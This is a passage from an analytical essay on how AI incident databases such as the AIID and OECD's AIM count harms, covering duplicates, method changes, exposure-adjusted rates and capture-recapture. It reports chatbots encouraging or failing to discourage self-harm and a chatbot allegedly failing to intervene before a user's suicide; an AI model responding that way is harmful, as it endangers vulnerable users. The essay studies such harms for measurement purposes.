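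The vote protects against a misleading summary, but it is reliable only if the articles are independent. If ten websites reprint the same wire story, that one account is counted as ten votes. Choosing three highly ranked outlets has a similar drawback, because local reporters may know more about an accident than reporters at the national papers that rank higher. The models also write the summary and details when an entry is added, so they can't use facts that emerge months later.

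The process runs daily and collects articles for four days after an event. The OECD warns that articles published later are likely to be recorded as a separate event. For example, if a robotaxi injures a cyclist in March, the first reports form one entry. If the cyclist sues in June and the company settles in October, each development produces a new cluster about the same injury. The grouping step might link them, but a summary of a settlement may not look much like a summary of a crash, so AIM could count one injury as three incidents.

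Mengesha and colleagues think the window affects AIM's counts, since coverage of an incident often continues for months or years. They also found that AIM includes many composite narratives, which are articles about a pattern or trend rather than a single event. A feature on the dangers of chatbots, for example, may mention several earlier cases and be counted as a separate incident. In one search on chatbots and self-harm, 77 matching entries for 2025 shrank to three individual cases once the researchers had removed composite narratives and duplicates.

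Even AIM's daily output is unclear. The OECD's page gives an average of around 10 incidents or hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. Between spring 2026 and the start of December, AIM's total grew by very roughly 25 a day, which is closer to the higher figure. This check is rough because the OECD has also been reclassifying older entries, which could raise or lower the total.

### How the AI Incident Database builds its records

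By spring 2026 the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of them (84%), or about 40 each. Most contributors submit articles they come across in their ordinary reading. Some use keyword alerts or searches, and some use language models and Google Translate to cover news in other languages. The database's coverage therefore depends on what a small group of people read, and the count could change visibly if a few of them changed their habits.

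Human editors then decide whether a submission describes a new incident, belongs to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. They can attach a lawsuit to the crash that caused it no matter how much later the suit is filed, which is an important advantage of the AIID over a four-day window. But editors also need rules for what counts as one incident, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes several cases where this is unclear.

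Some harms have no clear dates. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care. The AIID has a single entry for the scandal, though an editor could reasonably have made one for each family.

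A translation system can make the same sexist error for thousands of users. The AIID's editors have proposed calling such cases "variants" of a known incident when the system, causes and harms are similar. Editors sometimes have to group events together because a report lacks the detail to separate them, as when an investigation covers several car crashes collectively.

One entry concerns YouTube allegedly recommending content about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to say whether any particular viewer was harmed, but the editors include such cases because the effect on public debate may harm society as a whole.

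Some facts about an AI incident may be impossible to establish. Outsiders rarely know how the system was configured, and even its developer may have lost the logs. There may also be no way to determine whether the harm would have happened without the system.

Journalists also make counting harder by merging separate incidents into one story. Paeth and colleagues give the example of disinformation campaigns, which reporters often describe as single ongoing operations even though each contains many distinct harms. The AIID sometimes reflects this coverage with one entry for the whole campaign. An AIID entry can therefore cover one deepfake or hundreds, while AIM can have several entries for the same crash.

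### When a change of method looks like a change in the world

Suppose 400 incidents happen in each of two years. A database records 30% of them in the first year, then adds new sources and records 45% in the second. Its count rises by 50%, from 120 to 180, although the number of incidents stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues welcomed GDELT's growing number of sources, especially non-Western ones, but found that the project had not fully explained when and how it added them. A spike in GDELT's counts could therefore mean more events or more newspapers. ICEWS had kept a more consistent set of sources for nearly 25 years. *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records* also reports a gap in GDELT's published files from 14 June to 1 July 2025, with no documented cause. Anyone who charted the files without knowing about the gap could mistake it for a drop in events.

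The AIID had a similar dip in 2022. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute it to a reduced intake of reports rather than to fewer incidents. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and reports about it surged in 2023, but some of the apparent jump between the two years must come from the low 2022 count.

AIM changed more fundamentally in November 2024. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the earlier method, which resembled the sentence coding of GDELT and ICEWS. A program looked for two named entities in a sentence, such as Tesla and Autopilot, and judged whether the sentence described an AI incident involving them. The earlier definition of an incident also included potential harm and systems that merely failed to perform as expected. In testing, 89% of the sentences the program flagged described real incidents, and it found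 90% of the incidents in the test set. But 245 of the 339 test examples were incidents, so a program that flagged everything would have been right 72% of the time. In real news, where most sentences describe no incident, the share of false alarms could be much higher. A second program, which identified the type of harm, was right only 57% of the time.

The OECD is reclassifying its older entries with the new method, which is the right remedy. Until it finishes, a chart that crosses November 2024 may combine two definitions and two kinds of software. The software has probably changed at least once since then, because AIM groups entries with o3-mini, which OpenAI didn't release until January 2025. The OECD doesn't state on its page when AIM began using that model. A model that merges entries slightly more readily would lower the count even if harm stayed the same.

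Öberg argues for keeping definitions fixed, because researchers can't measure a trend if the definitions change along the way. ACLED defends wider coverage because rules about which conflicts to include can bias the research that relies on them. Both arguments have merit, and a database can address both by running its old and improved methods side by side for a few months. Users could then see how much of any jump in the counts came from the new methods.

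## What a rising incident count shows, and how to correct it

A database that never changed its methods could still record more incidents each year for three different reasons. People may be using AI more, each use may have become more dangerous, or a larger share of the harms may be reaching the database. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count mixes all three. They combine as a product:

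recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × reporting probability

Exposure is the number of people, uses or decisions in which a given harm could have occurred. Suppose robotaxis make 1 million trips in a year, one trip in 10,000 injures someone, and a database records half of the injuries, or 50 incidents. If it records 100 the next year, exposure may have doubled to 2 million trips, the cars may have become twice as dangerous, or the database may have recorded every injury. The number of trips may also have quadrupled while the risk per trip halved, which would mean the cars became safer.

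If a database contains duplicates, the last term becomes the average number of entries per incident. That average can be greater than one, so the term is no longer strictly a probability.

### Recent growth in the AIID and AIM

Atherton's quarterly roundup for August to October 2025 lists 101 new AIID incident numbers, and his next lists 108. The AI Incident Database (2026) roundup for February to April lists 109, and the one for May to July lists 148. By mid-November, the incident numbers had risen by another 210.

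Some of this growth came from editors searching Balkan and other southeastern European news sites between February and April for incidents they had missed earlier. The search made incidents in that region more likely to be recorded, without any change in harm there. Sorting incidents by the date they happened doesn't solve the problem, because counts for the latest months stay too low until late reports are added.

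AIM also grew by almost a third in seven months. The OECD listed about 14,783 incidents and hazards in early May 2026, about 18,100 in early October and about 19,533 at the start of December. But a running total would grow even if harm were falling. The rate of new entries is more informative, and it rose only a little, from about 22 a day between May and October to about 25 a day after that.

The OECD cautions on AIM's front page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share doesn't measure safety either, because it compares incidents with news about AI rather than with its use. If reporters write more business stories about AI, the share falls although nobody is safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and finds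 that some themes' shares of the coverage are growing. A theme's share can fall while its incidents increase, so these trends describe media attention better than they describe harm.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, argues that two effects bias the AIID's incident count in opposite directions. When the public is more interested in AI, people report more incidents, so the count can rise alongside use even if harm does not. As AI becomes routine, each incident attracts less coverage and more incidents go unreported. Trout and colleagues suspect the second effect is much larger.

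They also compared growth in incidents with growth in use. Their incident index averages lawsuits, safety disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and AIID entries on generative and frontier AI. Their usage index averages user numbers, messages, business spending, and the volume of text and other data that models process. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They take this as tentative evidence that frontier AI is becoming more reliable.

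This conclusion is shaky because, by the identity, dividing recorded incidents by exposure gives harm per exposure multiplied by the reporting probability. If under-reporting has grown as much as Trout and colleagues suspect, it could explain much of the fall. When they recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two data series each time, it fell in 44 cases. The result therefore doesn't depend on any one series, but this test can't detect a bias that several series share. Their only comparison within a single company found a much smaller fall. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, though better detection may have raised the first figure.

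### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate exposure and harm separately for one kind of incident. They considered conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many the chatbot encouraged these or failed to discourage them. No public source gives that number, so they built it up in three steps:

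1. They estimated how many people in the US used any chatbot each week, from ChatGPT's worldwide user numbers, the US share of its users and its share of web traffic to AI platforms. The result rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied this by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
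3. They multiplied again by the share of undesirable responses, which they derived from OpenAI's tests of its models. They used 60% until July 2025, 20% for August and September, and 8% from October.

The table compares the results with what they found in AIM.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
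| Harmful responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Distinct cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | × 3 |

On these estimates, the number of harmful responses rose by about two-thirds, and the rate per conversation fell by 44%. AIM's entries rose almost tenfold, so anyone who looked only at them would overestimate how much the problem had grown. The number of entries per harmful response rose nearly sixfold. Much of the increase in entries consisted of duplicates and composite narratives, and a rise from one distinct case to three is too small to show a trend.

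The AIID was equally misleading. From 2024 to 2025, matching entries rose from 2 to 12, but a language model's estimate of the number of harms in them rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries accounted for almost all of the increase in harms. One concerned OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other covered chatbot personas on several platforms.

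The main assumption behind the estimates is that OpenAI's figures hold for all platforms. This assumption became riskier over the two years, as OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60%. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, designs its chatbots to be engaging and agreeable, so they may respond quite differently from ChatGPT.

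A rough check suggests that the direction of the result could stay the same despite a large error here. If ChatGPT handled two-thirds of the conversations in 2025 and every other chatbot kept responding badly 60% of the time, there would have been about 5.1 million harmful responses instead of 4 million, and the rate per conversation would have fallen by 30% instead of 44%. The absolute numbers are less certain, because OpenAI ran its tests on deliberately challenging conversations, and chatbots may do better in ordinary ones. The estimates also count bad responses rather than injuries, so they can't show whether fewer users harmed themselves.

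Mengesha and colleagues classify this case as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is rising while harm per exposure falls or stays level. Total harm can still grow, as it did here. They give this classification a weight of only 58.6%, with 31.6% on "unclassifiable" and 9.8% on "escalating", which would mean that harm per exposure had risen too. The weights come from a simulation in which each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5.

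The 58.6% is a deliberately cautious score, not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation. With those margins of error, the chance that the rate fell by more than about 5% is roughly 82%, and the chance that it rose by more than 5% is roughly 14%. The method subtracts the 14% from the 82%, splits the resulting 68% between "mitigating" and "escalating" in the ratio 82 to 14, and labels the rest unclassifiable. The score depends on error margins that the researchers chose by judgement.

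### Adding sources and weighting the records

Adding sources helps most when they learn about incidents in different ways. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. One system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff, for example, supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%.

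AI incident databases have less varied sources to draw on. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) pooled the AIID, AIM and a third public collection, the AIAAIC Repository. They removed AIM entries that involved no actual harm or no contribution from AI, and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, about three times as many as the AIID and AIAAIC combined, but slightly fewer than AIM alone had listed in the spring. The pooled list was cleaner and broader, but all three databases rely on media coverage, so pooling couldn't add harms that the media had never covered.

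Another correction is to weight each record by the inverse of its reporting probability. If a database captures one case in ten, each entry counts as ten. Mengesha and colleagues apply this idea to cryptocurrency investment scams known as "pig butchering", which the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints about these scams in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025. Surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. Multiplying the complaints by about 20 gives roughly 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025.

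These totals depend heavily on surveys from 2005 to 2017. If 10% of today's victims complain, the true numbers are less than half these totals. Using the same weight for both years leaves the trend unchanged, so correcting the trend requires a separate reporting probability for each year. Weighting also can't correct for a harm that has no entries, because its weighted count is still zero.

Selection models estimate how the chance of being reported varies, then adjust the results for it. They need data on some unreported events, or a factor that affects reporting but not harm. An election might be such a factor for incidents involving hiring software, because it crowds out other news for a week or two. A dip in entries about hiring software during that period would then reflect reduced reporting rather than fairer software. An election wouldn't work for political deepfakes, because people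 make more of them when there is a vote to influence.

### Capture-recapture

Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. With n₁ fish in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the estimated total is:

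N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Epidemiologists apply the same formula to overlapping lists of patients, and a researcher could apply it to the AIID and AIM.

Suppose 1,000 incidents occur and half never reach the news. Two databases independently catch 200 and 300 of the 500 reported incidents, with 120 in common. The formula gives 200 × 300 / 120 = 500. The databases contain 380 distinct incidents, so the estimate correctly adds the 120 reported incidents that both missed. But it leaves out the 500 unreported incidents, because neither database could have caught them and the overlap contains no information about them.

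Real databases would also break the assumption of independence. If both tend to catch the biggest stories, they might have 160 incidents in common instead of 120, and the estimate would drop to 375. But if the researcher recognises only 80 of the 120 shared incidents, the estimate rises to 750. Both errors are likely with the AIID and AIM, which probably share many sources but divide events into entries differently. The errors could cancel out, but the researcher couldn't tell from the two lists whether they had.

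### Why severity is less helpful for AI

Weidmann's severity test assumes that journalists will hear about the deadliest attacks wherever they happen. But journalists can hear about a death without learning that AI was involved. Atherton's summer roundup includes the suicide of a web developer in Montreal. OpenAI allegedly failed to intervene in ChatGPT conversations before the death. Unless someone reads the chat logs, a death like this can appear in the news or in official statistics with no mention of a chatbot.

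The probability that such deaths are reported can also change quickly. After a few well-publicised lawsuits, more bereaved families may search a relative's phone for chats, which would raise the number of known cases even if the number of deaths stayed the same. The test would work better for robotaxis, because the absence of a driver is obvious at the scene. For discrimination in lending or hiring, there may be no deaths to sort by, and large losses can be as hard to trace to software as small ones.

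### Records that do not depend on the news

The best independent record is for automated vehicles. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes if automated driving was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reports per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5.

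A legal duty to report should keep the reporting probability high and fairly steady, so this fall is better evidence of improving safety than a similar fall in news-based incidents would be. The mileage is the less reliable part of the calculation, because the researchers had to extrapolate it from industry figures and Waymo's announcements.

Researchers could measure reporting probabilities directly by searching the AIID and AIM for each of these crashes and calculating what share appears, by severity, city and company. Allmendinger and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, taking incidents from the pooled databases and looking for them in companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

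Of the 9,001 incidents, 1,901 involved a company with suitable filings from before and after the event. In half of these, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before or after. The filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

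These results show that an official record can have a strong selection bias of its own. Companies must disclose risks that matter to investors, so a harm that costs the company nothing may never appear in its SEC filings. A researcher who used those filings to check the AIID would be comparing two selective lists. The results provide little evidence of what the databases miss, since every incident in the study came from a database.

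Platform data have a similar weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on moderation and on reports of child abuse material, but Trout and colleagues note that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. The figures also include harms the companies prevented. A single policy change can dominate the totals. In 2024, OpenAI's bulk removal of publicly discoverable chat links made up over 80% of the moderation actions the company took on its own initiative. Court records are easier to inspect, but the number of lawsuits depends on lawyers and legal theories as well as on harm.

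New reporting laws will give governments more information about incidents, but researchers may not be able to use it, because the laws in the EU, California and New York don't require publication. China has required providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government since 2023, but illegal content is a different category from harm. Without releasing individual reports, authorities could still help researchers by publishing totals for each type of incident or checking their own records against the AIID and AIM.

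### News reports as evidence of how people respond

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) accept in *From Incidents to Insights* that the AIID is neither complete nor representative, and that news reports usually lack the technical detail developers would need to avoid repeating a failure. They argue that the reports are still good evidence of how companies, victims, lawmakers and the public respond to harm. A news article may be a poor source on why an algorithm failed, but it can accurately record that parents organised a meeting or that a company blamed its supplier.

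An analysis of 962 incidents found that knowing who was responsible didn't necessarily lead to more accountability. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of the 48 incidents with a tagged response. Incidents in which both the developer and the deployer were unknown made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with responses. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the responses came from victims, campaigners and legislators rather than from the people who made the images.

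One case concerned AI-generated nude images of pupils at a high school in New Jersey. The researchers could follow the aftermath through the reports. Parents demanded action, the school promised to educate pupils, the police investigated but could not recover the images, and people called for new laws. Official statements from the companies responsible were much rarer. Only five of the 163 reports that the AIID's editors had tagged as responses met the database's own definition.

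This is a sound use of news reports, but selection bias can affect it too. Public outcry helps get an incident into the news, so the AIID tends to include incidents that provoked a response and omit those that people quietly accepted. It also omits cases where a company apologised and paid compensation privately. The database can therefore show what kinds of response occur and how they unfold, but it is an unreliable guide to how often companies respond to the harm they cause.
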